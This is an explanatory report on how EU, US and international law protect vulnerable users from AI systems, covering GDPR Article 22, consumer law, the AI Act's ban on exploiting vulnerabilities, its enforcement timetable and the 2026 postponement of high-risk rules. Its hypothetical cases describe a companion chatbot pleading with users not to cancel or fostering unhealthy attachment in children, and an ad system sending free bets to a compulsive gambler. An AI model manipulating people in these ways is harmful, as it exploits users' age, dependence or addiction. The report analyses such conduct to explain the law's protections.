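# AI and the rights of vulnerable users: what is promised and what is enforced

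## Who counts as vulnerable and how a right is enforced

Companies and public bodies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to rank job applicants, watch students during exams, decide how many hours of home care people receive and keep lonely people company. Vulnerable users are those more exposed to harm from these systems because of age, disability, illness or poverty, or because they depend on the body that runs the system. Governments, international organisations and companies have made promises to them in documents that range from ethical guidelines to statutes backed by fines. How much a promise helps someone who has already been harmed depends mostly on which kind of document contains it.

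Suppose a woman loses three hours of daily home care after software rescores her needs. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, states in its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that a person in her position should be able to learn the reasons for the decision and object to a designated member of staff who can correct it. All 193 member states adopted that text, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*. But they apply it "on a voluntary basis", and she cannot sue under it if the care agency ignores her letter. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, is narrower but enforceable. If software made the decision without any real human involvement, she can complain to a national data protection authority, which can order changes, or go to court.

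The UNESCO passage is a declared principle, meaning a statement of how AI should treat people that no one risks a lawsuit or a fine for breaking. The GDPR gives her an individual right, which is a legal claim that a particular person can assert. Enforcement is what a regulator, court or claimant does to make someone comply, pay or repair a harm. A remedy is whatever reaches the harmed person, such as money, a corrected decision, deleted data or a changed product. Enforcement can happen without a remedy, as when a regulator fines a company, the money goes to the treasury, and the person who complained receives only a letter.

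### Two meanings of vulnerability

EU consumer law assumes by default that consumers need little help. The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) bans business practices that fall short of professional diligence and distort what people decide to buy, keep or cancel. Practices are assessed by their effect on the "average consumer", who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. This consumer is a legal fiction, and judges have to work out how such a person would typically react.

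Under Article 5(3) of the Directive, courts judge some practices from the position of the average member of a vulnerable group. This applies when a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group who are particularly vulnerable to it because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", and the trader could reasonably have foreseen this. For example, a companion chatbot might plead with users who try to cancel a paid subscription. If the average adult would cancel anyway, the plea is lawful under the ordinary test. But if thirteen-year-olds predictably keep paying, the court asks how the average thirteen-year-old would react, and may find the same plea unlawful. However, because the provision says "only", the company can argue that the people affected no longer form an identifiable group if the plea also works on many lonely adults.

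Legal scholars criticise this clause. Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2022), in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy*, describe it as a perspective for judging a practice and find its role in actual disputes "extremely limited". It places no additional duties on sellers towards vulnerable consumers. Aiming a sales message at them is not unfair in itself, though a separate rule bans urging children directly to buy. The clause also omits poverty. Lanza (2023), in the master's thesis *Vulnerability and AI-based technologies*, quotes the consumer lawyer Christine Riefa's view that low income does not normally make a consumer vulnerable under the Directive, because poverty is a matter for welfare law. The Directive also governs only traders dealing with consumers. A welfare office that cuts a benefit is not a trader, so the person who lives on that benefit has to rely on other law.

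The other meaning treats vulnerability as something that can happen to anyone. Its best-known version is in *The Vulnerable Subject* (2008), where the American legal theorist Martha Fineman calls vulnerability "universal and constant, inherent in the human condition". Everybody can fall ill and relies on others, so Fineman argues that the law should focus less on which groups deserve protection and more on how institutions distribute advantage and security. This reverses the Directive's scheme by making the vulnerable person the normal case.

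Helberger and colleagues apply the idea to online markets under the name "digital vulnerability". A company that runs an app can change the screen at any time, show different versions to different people and keep whichever one sells more. It also learns more about each user as their relationship continues, and can use the data to build a persuasion profile, an estimate of which kinds of pressure work on that person. Helberger and colleagues borrow a distinction from philosophy to explain why this matters before anything has gone wrong. A customer whose profile has not been used is *dispositionally* vulnerable, because the means of manipulation already exist. The vulnerability becomes *occurrent* when it shows itself, for instance when the company uses the profile and the pressure works.

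One objection to calling everyone vulnerable is that the word stops picking out the people who most need help. Helberger and colleagues cite the political theorist Alyson Cole, who argues that so broad a concept obscures the needs of specific groups. *Beyond Identities* (Fineman, 2012) partly answers this by saying that vulnerability is universal but each person's experience of it is "particular, varied, and unique". Helberger and colleagues likewise deny that everyone is vulnerable to the same degree. These replies answer the objection in theory, but they leave a judge with a practical difficulty. It is much harder to prove that a recently widowed man was susceptible to a chatbot in a particular month than to prove a date of birth or a diagnosis, and it would have been harder still for the company to foresee his susceptibility.

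Official thinking has nonetheless moved towards the situational view. A 2023 report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) found that most if not all consumers may experience vulnerability in the digital age. The European Commission's 2021 guidance on the Directive treats vulnerability as dynamic and the list in Article 5(3) as open-ended. But guidance does not bind courts, and Lanza expects uncertainty about how national judges will use it. Terryn and Martos Marquez, in *AI and Consumer Protection*, doubt that reinterpreting "vulnerability" will be enough and want the law to deal with how online marketplaces are built. The Directive itself still contains the old list. The EU's later ban on AI that exploits vulnerable people also uses a list, but it includes a person's social or economic situation.

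### What the declarations promise

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), usually called the OECD AI Principles, is the oldest of the intergovernmental texts on AI. It had 47 adherents, including the EU, when the OECD (2024) announced its latest revision. Under the principles, people adversely affected by an AI system should receive information that enables them to challenge its output. The principles do not name children or disabled people, and the nearest phrase is a reference to including "underrepresented populations". OECD recommendations are not legally binding, but governments that sign up make a political commitment to do their best to follow them.

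UNESCO's Recommendation is as voluntary as the OECD text, but its wording goes much further. It lists children, older people, disabled people and the ill as people whom AI may assist or care for, and whose dignity no one should undermine in the process. It also calls for access to AI's benefits that takes account of the needs of different age groups and disabled people, and for an effective remedy against algorithmic discrimination.

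Two older United Nations treaties bind the states that have ratified them, although neither mentions AI. The Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) makes the child's best interests a primary consideration in all actions concerning children. The Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) prohibits discrimination, counts the refusal of a reasonable accommodation as discrimination, and requires states to make information technology accessible. The United States has signed both treaties but has not ratified either. The EU is a party to the disability convention, and its general law on AI, the AI Act, reflects the duty to make technology accessible. Noori (2025), in a guide for the European Disability Forum, notes that the Act's preamble refers to the convention and that developers of the most strictly regulated systems must make them accessible. A disabled person can rely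 on a provision like that, but not directly on the convention, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2014, in a case about leave from work for a mother through surrogacy, that the convention's provisions are not precise enough to have direct effect in EU law.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU and larger than it, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024, but the treaty does not yet bind anyone. It has an article on the rights of disabled people and children and a chapter on remedies. Its status list shows 21 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom, and one ratification, by the EU, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May 2026. To enter into force, the treaty needs five ratifications, three of them by Council of Europe member states, according to the encyclopedia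 article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member state, so at least three member states still have to ratify. Even then, the treaty may add little for someone harmed by a company, because the EU has declared that it will apply the treaty to private companies through the AI Act, which is already law.

Most company principles are as unenforceable as the OECD's. But under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a business misleads consumers if it advertises that it follows a code of conduct but breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in it, and if the breach is likely to affect what the average consumer decides. A commitment in the code to delete every under-age account within 30 days could pass that test, but a promise to "put children first" would not. The rule therefore gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague.

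### Four bodies of law

A person harmed by an AI system in Europe or the United States can turn to four kinds of law. The same conduct can break several of them at once, so Terryn and Martos Marquez argue that authorities cannot enforce consumer law separately from data protection law.

The newest kind of law is written specifically for AI. In the EU this is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which lawmakers amended in July 2026. Noori compares it to a product safety law. It places duties on the provider, which develops and supplies a system, and on the deployer, which uses it on people. It bans a few uses and sets its strictest duties for high-risk systems, including many in education, hiring and public benefits. The amendment postponed those high-risk duties. National market surveillance authorities check systems in use and can order changes or impose fines. Individuals can complain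 to these authorities, and people significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask the deployer for an explanation. The Act contains no right to damages. Suzuki-Klasen (2026), in *Can we CREATe a Pro-Consumer AI Regulation?*, observes that its stated aims do not mention consumers. The United States has no general federal AI law, only a growing number of state laws.

Data protection law applies to AI systems that process personal data. Its most direct rule on AI is Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human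 intervention and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own safeguards.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an official who glances at a score and signs the form may take the decision outside it. The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a score already counts as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR and can fine companies up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Individuals can complain, sue and claim damages, and can ask a non-profit association to act for them. Helberger and colleagues note that data protection law has mostly treated only minors as vulnerable. The United States has no general federal counterpart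 to the GDPR, though the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general enforce a federal law on the online data of children under 13.

Consumer protection law deals with businesses that mislead or pressure their customers. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, each country decides whether complaints go to a court or an authority, but it must let people or organisations with a legitimate interest, including competitors, bring them. They need not prove loss or intent to stop a practice. The court or authority can also require a trader to provide evidence for its factual claims, and can treat them as false if it doesn't, which is useful against a company that boasts about what its AI can do.

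The Directive left compensation to national law until the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/2161 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) gave harmed consumers a right to compensation and, where relevant, a lower price or an end to the contract. For coordinated cross-border cases, it also required countries to set their maximum fine at no less than 4 per cent of the trader's annual turnover there. A separate European Union directive on representative actions lets approved associations seek redress for a whole group as well as an order to stop the practice. In the United States, the equivalent is the law against unfair or deceptive practices. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the federal version, under which consumers cannot sue. State attorneys general enforce the state versions, and many states also let individuals sue. In 2021 the Supreme Court removed the Commission's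 main route to recovering money for consumers in court, leaving it with narrower and slower ones.

Anti-discrimination law is the most personal of the four, because the claim usually belongs to the individual. It also applies well to AI despite its age. A hiring program with no data on disability may still screen out disabled applicants through a proxy, a neutral-looking item such as an employment gap that stands in for the protected trait. US law calls this disparate impact, which means discrimination shown by a rule's unequal effect on a protected group, without proof of intent. EU law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, a job applicant can sue an employer after filing a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for discrimination at work. The EU's general directive on disability and age discrimination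 covers only employment and training, so a disabled person whom an automated system rejects as a tenant has to rely on national law. Noori recommends equality law and data protection law as the alternatives when a tool falls outside the AI Act's definition of an AI system.

### Six questions for every case

How far any of these rights reaches in practice depends on the answers to six questions, and a "no" to an early question usually settles the later ones.

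1. Is there a binding rule? The OECD and UNESCO texts fail here, and so do most company principles.

2. Does it apply yet? Legislators often set a date years after adoption. The consumer's right to compensation dates from November 2019, but national rules had to apply only from May 2022. Two years after that, the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)258* (2024) listed individual redress among the most frequent problems in the way countries had written the amendments into national law.

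3. Does an authority have the power and the staff to act? A high maximum fine means little if a country has not yet named the authority that is to impose it, or if that authority has two people for the whole subject.

4. Can the person find out that AI was used, and complain? Suzuki-Klasen points out that EU law has no general duty to tell consumers that a business is using AI, only narrower ones, such as the duty to disclose that an automated decision personalised a price. A rejected applicant who never learns that software did the sorting has no reason to invoke Article 22.

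5. Was there a finding? A court or regulator may decide that someone broke the law. Many cases end earlier, in a settlement in which the company pays or changes its product and admits nothing, and the next claimant then has no ruling to rely on.

6. What did the person receive? A fine paid to the state does not count, nor does a promise to treat future users better. Restored care hours would count, and so would damages, a reopened job application or the deletion of a child's data.

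## The EU ban on AI that exploits vulnerable people

The AI Act's strongest protection for vulnerable users is Article 5(1)(b), which bans marketing, supplying or using an AI system that exploits a person's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies if the system's purpose or effect is to distort the behaviour of that person or someone in the same group, and if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A company that breaks the ban risks the highest fines in the Act, up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

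The ban covers only AI that influences people's behaviour, so it leaves out many cases of unfair treatment. The woman who lost three hours of home care after software rescored her needs may have a good case that the software treated her unfairly, but the ban is unlikely to help her because the software did not push her into doing anything. The same goes for a job applicant whom a program rejects, or a student whom it wrongly reports for cheating. The ban can help only people whom an AI system persuades, sells to or keeps hooked, such as a child with a talking toy or an older man who receives a personalised scam offer.

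### The elements of the ban

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) contain the most detailed official reading of the ban's wording. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission asks for all the bans to be read narrowly, given the size of the fines. It also recommends a precautionary approach where harm to children and other vulnerable groups is uncertain, so an authority deciding a borderline case could cite the guidelines either for or against applying the ban.

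Age covers everyone under 18, as well as older people whose mental capacity has declined or who struggle with new technology. Disability means a long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairment that, together with other barriers, hinders a person's participation in society. Social or economic situation is looser. The Act's preamble mentions people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities, and the Commission adds that temporary unemployment, over-indebtedness or migration status may count. Loneliness does not count, because anyone can be lonely.

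The Commission treats the list of vulnerabilities in consumer law as open-ended and the one in the AI Act as closed. A lonely widower whom a chatbot persuades to spend ruinously would therefore have to rely on the separate ban in Article 5(1)(a) on subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques. That ban protects everyone, but he would have to identify the technique and show that it appreciably impaired his ability to make an informed decision.

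Exploitation means making use of a vulnerability in a harmful way. The Commission's examples include a toy that rewards children for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects, and a system that targets poor postcodes with adverts for predatory loans. The ban does not cover an app that a blind person cannot operate, because the app does not make use of her blindness. A biased system that treats poor people worse does not automatically exploit them, unless the company knows that the system discriminates unlawfully, knows that significant harm is likely and fails to correct it.

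Nobody has to prove intent, because a distorting effect is enough. The distortion must be material, meaning that it substantially influences what someone does. The Commission borrows from consumer law the rule that this influence need only be likely. Unlike Article 5(1)(a), the ban does not require separate proof that the person could no longer make an informed decision, since the vulnerability already reduces that ability.

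The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission tells authorities to consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether small effects add up. On this basis, a companion chatbot with a human manner stays lawful if it keeps users engaged without causing unhealthy dependence, but a similar design may fall under the ban if it fosters unhealthy attachment in children and manipulates how long they stay. The two could look identical at release, and the difference might take months to appear. The company has a defence if the harm came from something outside the system that it could not reasonably have foreseen.

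The ban applies only if all the conditions hold at once and there is a plausible causal link from the exploitation to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a blog series from the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, calls this a high threshold with "some highly subjective elements".

### A test case: betting adverts

Online betting shows how hard the threshold is to reach. *Civil Law Remedies as Tools for Regulatory Guidance and Enforcement* (Bello y Villarino, 2025) uses it as a case study, with evidence from Australia because there is no comparable study elsewhere. Outsiders rarely see personalised adverts, which disappear quickly and differ between users, so volunteers in the Australian Ad Observatory project donated records of the adverts Facebook showed them. Researchers found that adverts for BitStarz, an offshore casino, were reaching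 people in Australia, where it is illegal to run or advertise such a service. They argue that the delivery algorithms learn from users' reactions and place offers when people are most susceptible, for instance during major sporting events. Australian regulators could block the casino's website but had no power to make Facebook remove the adverts.

The AI Act does not govern that case, so here is a hypothetical European one. A bookmaker advertises through a system that learns who is likely to deposit money. Nobody programs it to look for problem gamblers. It learns that people who have just lost heavily respond well to a free bet late at night, and it sends one to a man who has been gambling compulsively for years.

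The system is plainly AI, but the man may not belong to a protected group, because addiction is not on the list. Psychiatrists recognise gambling disorder as a mental disorder, so a court might accept it as a disability, though the Commission's guidelines do not settle the point. If he is deep in debt, the ban may cover him because of his economic situation, though it would be odd to protect him only after his losses had ruined him. Bello y Villarino reads the provision more generously and would include people whose weakness at a given moment comes from a mixture of personality, earlier addiction and cognitive differences. This reading is hard to reconcile with the Commission's closed list, and the Court of Justice would have to choose between them.

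The ban covers effects as well as aims, which weakens the bookmaker's defence that it exploited no one because advertising is lawful in itself and the system only looked for likely customers. If the bookmaker's own figures showed that the customers who responded best were compulsive gamblers, and it carried on, it could hardly call the result an accident. Harm is probably the easiest element to prove here. A single free bet costs the man little, but a year of them may cost him his savings, and the Commission lets authorities count cumulative effects.

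Material distortion is the hardest element to prove. The man was gambling before the offer arrived and might well have bet that night without it. An authority has to show that the system's use of his condition was likely to change his behaviour, and that this change led to the loss. A more severe addiction makes his vulnerability easier to prove, but it also makes it harder to show that the advert made a difference. The best evidence would be a comparison between similar gamblers who did and did not receive the offer. Advertisers often run such tests but keep the results to themselves. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, national authorities can obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, but the Act gives the gambler no such power.

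A vulnerable user may do better under consumer law, which has no threshold of significant harm. The AI Act is broader in scope, since it also covers psychological and physical harm and applies outside commerce.

### When authorities could start to enforce it

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, including to systems already on the market. Sources give different dates for when authorities could begin to enforce it. The Future of Privacy Forum gives 2 August 2025. In its guidelines, the European Commission also expected the chapters on "governance, enforcement and penalties" to apply from that day. But the Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

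The timetable in Article 113 of the Act makes 2 August 2026 a better date for the start of enforcement than 2 August 2025. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, shows that the Act applies from 2 August 2026 except for the parts that Article 113 lists. Those exceptions include Chapter VII on governance and Chapter XII on penalties, which applied from 2 August 2025. From that date, countries were supposed to have fines in their law and an authority to impose them. Chapter IX on market surveillance, which contains the Act's procedures for investigating a system and ordering changes, is not listed, so it began to apply only on 2 August 2026. Prighter's *Post-market monitoring, information sharing and market surveillance* places Articles 72 to 94 in that chapter, including the procedure for dealing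 with risky systems and the right to complain.

For eighteen months, companies had to obey a ban that no authority could enforce with the Act's full powers. When the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed enforcement in early 2026, no authority had announced any action under any of the Act's bans. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirmed that enforcement began on 2 August.

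### Who enforces it

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities and a single point of contact for the public. Most missed the deadline. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, counted only eight contact points for the 27 countries in March 2026. The European Commission marked three of those, in Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, as awaiting a final national decision.

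A country could be working on the subject even if its row in the list was empty. Germany's row was empty, for example, although its network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains the bans in *Prohibited practices*. But a person who wanted to complain in Germany, France or Poland could not find an address in the list.

Progress after March is harder to measure. In May the European Commission wrote that countries were still designating authorities. In July lawmakers acknowledged the "delayed establishment" of national governance in the preamble to the regulation that amended the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union. When enforcement began in August, the Commission gave no new count and warned that success would depend on countries designating their authorities properly and giving them enough resources.

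Three kinds of body now enforce the ban. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, handles AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor handles systems that EU institutions use, and national authorities handle the rest.

A user cannot easily tell which body is responsible. A complaint about a companion app belongs with a national authority if a small company built the app on another firm's model, but with the AI Office if the company also made the model. Either body could be responsible for betting adverts, depending on whether Facebook's system or the bookmaker's own software picked the audience.

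Some countries split their share of enforcement among several authorities. A bill that Ireland published in February 2026 would have the central bank enforce the bans in financial services and the employment tribunal service enforce the ban on reading workers' emotions. The media regulator and the data protection authority would each enforce certain other parts, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Specialised bodies know their sectors, but people who complain have to find the right one themselves unless the central contact point redirects their complaint.

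Fines are also less certain for public bodies than for companies. Each member state decides whether and to what extent its authority can fine them. The maximum fine for the EU's own institutions is 1.5 million euros.

### What the first review found

The Act requires the European Commission to consider every year whether the list of bans needs changing. For its first review, dated May 2026, the Commission asked member states, consulted the public and studied reports of incidents. Most of the states at a meeting in May 2025 saw no reason to amend the list, and nine confirmed this in writing. At the time of the meeting, the ban was three months old and enforcement was more than a year away, and the states told the Commission that they lacked practical experience.

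The public consultation in June and July 2025 drew 547 responses. Just over 10 per cent of respondents proposed further bans. The Commission reported that a significant number considered the existing list of bans sufficient, but it counted respondents who had skipped the question among them. Companies sent 150 of the responses, civil society organisations 56 and consumer organisations five. The consultation was mainly about the high-risk rules, so if a company that came to comment on those rules skipped the question about bans, that is weak evidence that the ban protects vulnerable people well enough.

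To find incidents, the Commission relied mainly on an OECD database that uses AI to collect cases, mostly from news reports. The database held 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU law. The Commission selected about 30 per cent for closer study, and roughly two-thirds of those, some 750 incidents, either fell under a ban or came close enough to need checking. It published no figure for incidents involving exploited vulnerabilities. Its examples of incidents that the bans probably covered were emotion recognition at work and live biometric identification.

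The Commission admits that the incident summaries were often too short to classify and that many came from outside Europe. News reports are also a poor source for this kind of harm. Journalists can report a wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error, but a gambler who never learns that software timed an offer has nothing to tell them. The review is therefore poor evidence of how common exploitation is. Because there had been no enforcement, the Commission had no case files and saw little basis for changing the law.

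The review did find one gap. The Commission's own 2025 guidelines had listed generators of child sexual abuse material as an example of significant harm to children under Article 5(1)(b), but the review concluded that the provision does not cover them because they do not manipulate a child into harmful behaviour. To close the gap, the July amendment added separate bans on that material and on sexual images of real people without their consent, which apply from 2 December 2026.

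The Commission listed other concerns for monitoring. One member state and several respondents had raised concerns about companion and mental-health chatbots. The Commission replied that the most harmful ones may already fall under Article 5(1)(a) or (b), and that it would collect more evidence. It gave a similar answer on addictive design. It also wants to see how national authorities interpret "significant" financial harm from scams.

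### Complaints and lawsuits

Since August 2026, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the relevant market surveillance authority. *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, notes that complainants need not show a specific interest of their own, so a teacher or a charity can complain on behalf of children who would not do so themselves. The AI Office has opened an online complaint tool for the systems it supervises.

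The authority largely decides what happens to a complaint. Under Article 85, complaints "shall be taken into account" in market surveillance, and authorities handle them under their own procedures (Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the wording after the July amendment). The article does not require an authority to investigate a particular complaint, decide it or tell the complainant the outcome. The GDPR is stricter, because a data protection authority must investigate a complaint to the extent appropriate, and the complainant can go to court if she hears nothing for three months.

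In the preamble, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 170* page, lawmakers assert that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" to people whom AI systems harm. That is true for some people. The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product and covers injury and medically recognised psychological harm, so it could help the family of a child who fell while following a toy's instructions. It does not cover purely financial loss, such as the gambler's, and it applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive that would sometimes have let courts presume the causal link that is so hard to prove in the betting case, but it later withdrew the proposal.

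Lawyers disagree about whether someone can sue under the ban itself. The European Commission says in its guidelines that the bans have direct effect, so people affected can rely on them in national courts and ask for an interim injunction. Bello y Villarino also thinks courts should accept such suits, but reports that general opinion seems to be against them. Bello y Villarino is more cautious by the end of the article, and does not propose direct private enforcement of Article 5(1)(b), because it might distort the market.

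Its main proposal is based on Spain's 1908 usury law, which is still in force. A court can annul a loan if the interest is far above the normal rate and the borrower accepted it out of distress, inexperience or limited mental capacity. The borrower then repays only the sum borrowed and recovers any interest already paid. A lender who loses three such cases faces a statutory fine of 500 to 5,000 pesetas (about 3 to 30 euros). Under the proposal, people would sue AI companies under ordinary contract or consumer law, and the authority would act after a company lost repeatedly.

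Under this model, a judge can look closely at what happened to one person, which an authority responsible for thousands of systems can seldom do. But the model depends on people who are willing and able to sue. Few compulsive gamblers who have run out of money will sue over an advert they can no longer find, especially when the defendant holds the data.

A collective action would ease this problem, because a consumer association could run the case and gather evidence from many people at once. The AI Act amends the EU's directive on representative actions so that approved associations can use that procedure against breaches of the Act. The text reproduced by Osborne Clarke dates this change to 27 July 2026. An association could ask a court to stop the betting adverts. Compensation would be harder to get, because the directive allows only the kinds of redress that EU or national law already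 provides, and the AI Act provides none. The association would therefore do best to seek the order under the ban and compensation under consumer law. Collective actions work only against businesses, since the directive protects consumers. If a public body's AI system manipulated a person who depends on its benefits, a collective action would not be available, even though the ban would cover her.

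## Postponed rules for AI in schools, jobs and benefits

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems cover the uses listed in its Annex III, including admitting and grading students, watching them during tests, filtering job applications, and deciding who receives or loses essential public benefits. The Act's ban on exploitation usually does not apply to these uses. Companies and public bodies were due to follow the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026, but days before that date an amendment moved the start to 2 December 2027.

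### What the rules would give people

Under the high-risk rules, the care agency would have to tell the woman who lost three hours of home care that an AI system made the decision or helped to make it. The agency would have to put someone with the training and authority to overrule the score in charge of the system. Employers would also have to tell staff and their representatives before using such a system at work.

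Under Article 27, the agency would have to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says the assessment must describe how and how often the system will be used, which groups it is likely to affect and what specific harm it could do them. The assessment must also explain how people will supervise the system and what they will do if harm occurs. The market surveillance authority would receive the results, and a summary would go into a public EU database, with exceptions for policing and migration.

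Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A supermarket chain that uses AI to filter job applications does not have to carry one out. The care agency would, but it would write the assessment itself, and the woman would have no right under the Act to contest it.

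Under Article 86, she would have an individual right to ask the agency for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way, and if she considers that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. *EU AI Act Article 86*, an anonymous online guide at agentliability-eu.pages.dev, points out that the right also covers decisions in which a human took part, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR does not. She could use the explanation in an appeal, though it would not itself restore her care hours.

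Article 6(3), known as the filter, exempts a listed system from most of these duties if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only "a narrow procedural task" or a preparatory one. The filter does not cover systems that profile people, so it should not exempt most software that scores applicants or claimants. But the provider is the first to judge whether its system qualifies. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights found that people who worked with the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk, and warns that providers could use the filter to avoid the safeguards.

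### The new dates

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act. Those sections set out which systems are high-risk, the requirements for those systems, and the obligations of providers and deployers. They include the duties to notify people, to provide for human oversight and, under Article 27, to assess the impact on fundamental rights.

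| Rule | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Notice, human oversight and rights assessments for AI in education, jobs and benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
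| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026, at least on paper |
| Duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI system | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission proposed the change in November 2025, the European Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026, and the Council, where national governments vote, adopted it on 29 June. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

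The amendment also widens an exemption from the high-risk rules. Under Article 111(2), a system that was on the market before the rules' start date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Lawmakers postponed this cut-off along with the start date, so a hiring program launched in 2027 can now be exempt. The preamble extends the exemption to later copies of the same model if the design stays the same. Hiring software changes often, so many products will probably lose the exemption, but the provider is the first to judge whether a change is significant.

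Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. If the woman's care agency doesn't change its current software, she could wait until then for the rules to cover it. An applicant rejected by an older program could wait indefinitely if that program stays unchanged.

### Whether anyone can demand an explanation now

The amendment did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026. A claimant could argue that Annex III already lists the systems and that lawmakers would have postponed the right if they had wanted to delay it.

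The argument against is stronger. Article 86 covers decisions based on a "high-risk" system listed in Annex III, and the provision that makes those systems high-risk, Article 6(2), does not apply until December 2027. There is also a second obstacle. Under Article 111(2), "this Regulation", apart from the bans, applies to operators of older high-risk systems only if the design changes significantly after the start date. Operators include deployers, and every system in use today counts as older. So even a court that accepted the claimant's reading of Annex III might find that the care agency owes her nothing yet.

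In practice, a deployer can explain a score only if it knows how the software works, and the provider's duty to supply that information has also been postponed. The Court of Justice may eventually have to decide the point, but a person who needs an explanation before December 2027 cannot count on Article 86.

### The argument over the delay

According to the amendment's preamble, lawmakers delayed the rules because technical standards and official guidance were late, many countries had not set up their authorities, and starting on time would have raised costs too much. A company that follows the standards is presumed to comply with the Act, but the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had not finished writing them. The Commission did not publish draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk until 19 May 2026, and the consultation on them ended ten days before the rules were due to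 start. A small company that sells marking software to schools could not have been sure in time whether the rules covered its product.

Laura Caroli, who worked on the Act in the European Parliament, gives less weight to the standards in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* because they are voluntary and a company can prove compliance in other ways. The Act does legally require national enforcement, so Caroli considers the member states' delays the more substantial problem. When the Future of Privacy Forum checked the Commission's list of national contact points after the amendment appeared, the list named the same eight countries as in March. With the rules postponed, the people they were meant to protect bear the consequences of the governments' lateness.

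*The AI Omnibus*, a joint analysis by AlgorithmWatch and other European organisations, argues that the amendment "should not have happened". The rights groups wanted the Commission to deal with the same problems by supporting the original timetable with guidance, resources, strong enforcement and timely work on standards. They object that it instead reopened the law, which had been agreed after years of negotiation, before some of its most important safeguards had begun to apply.

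Delay is much easier to justify for the technical requirements than for the duty to notify people. A provider may well need a standard to test whether its software is accurate and robust, but an employer can tell applicants that software ranks them without one. The employer does need to know whether its system counts as high-risk, though guidelines could have settled that for the obvious cases within a few months. Lawmakers postponed everything in the three sections together, when they could have kept the notice duty on its original date and delayed the technical requirements.

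The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticises the amendment from the opposite side, as someone who thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) argues that the delay fixed nothing. The standards are still unfinished, and a single set has to serve fields as different as healthcare, policing and education. Too few organisations are qualified to carry out the outside checks that some products need. Raposo writes that the amendment "gives everyone more time to remain uncertain". Raposo also doubts that complicated rules protect people, because such rules favour whoever has the most lawyers, money and time.

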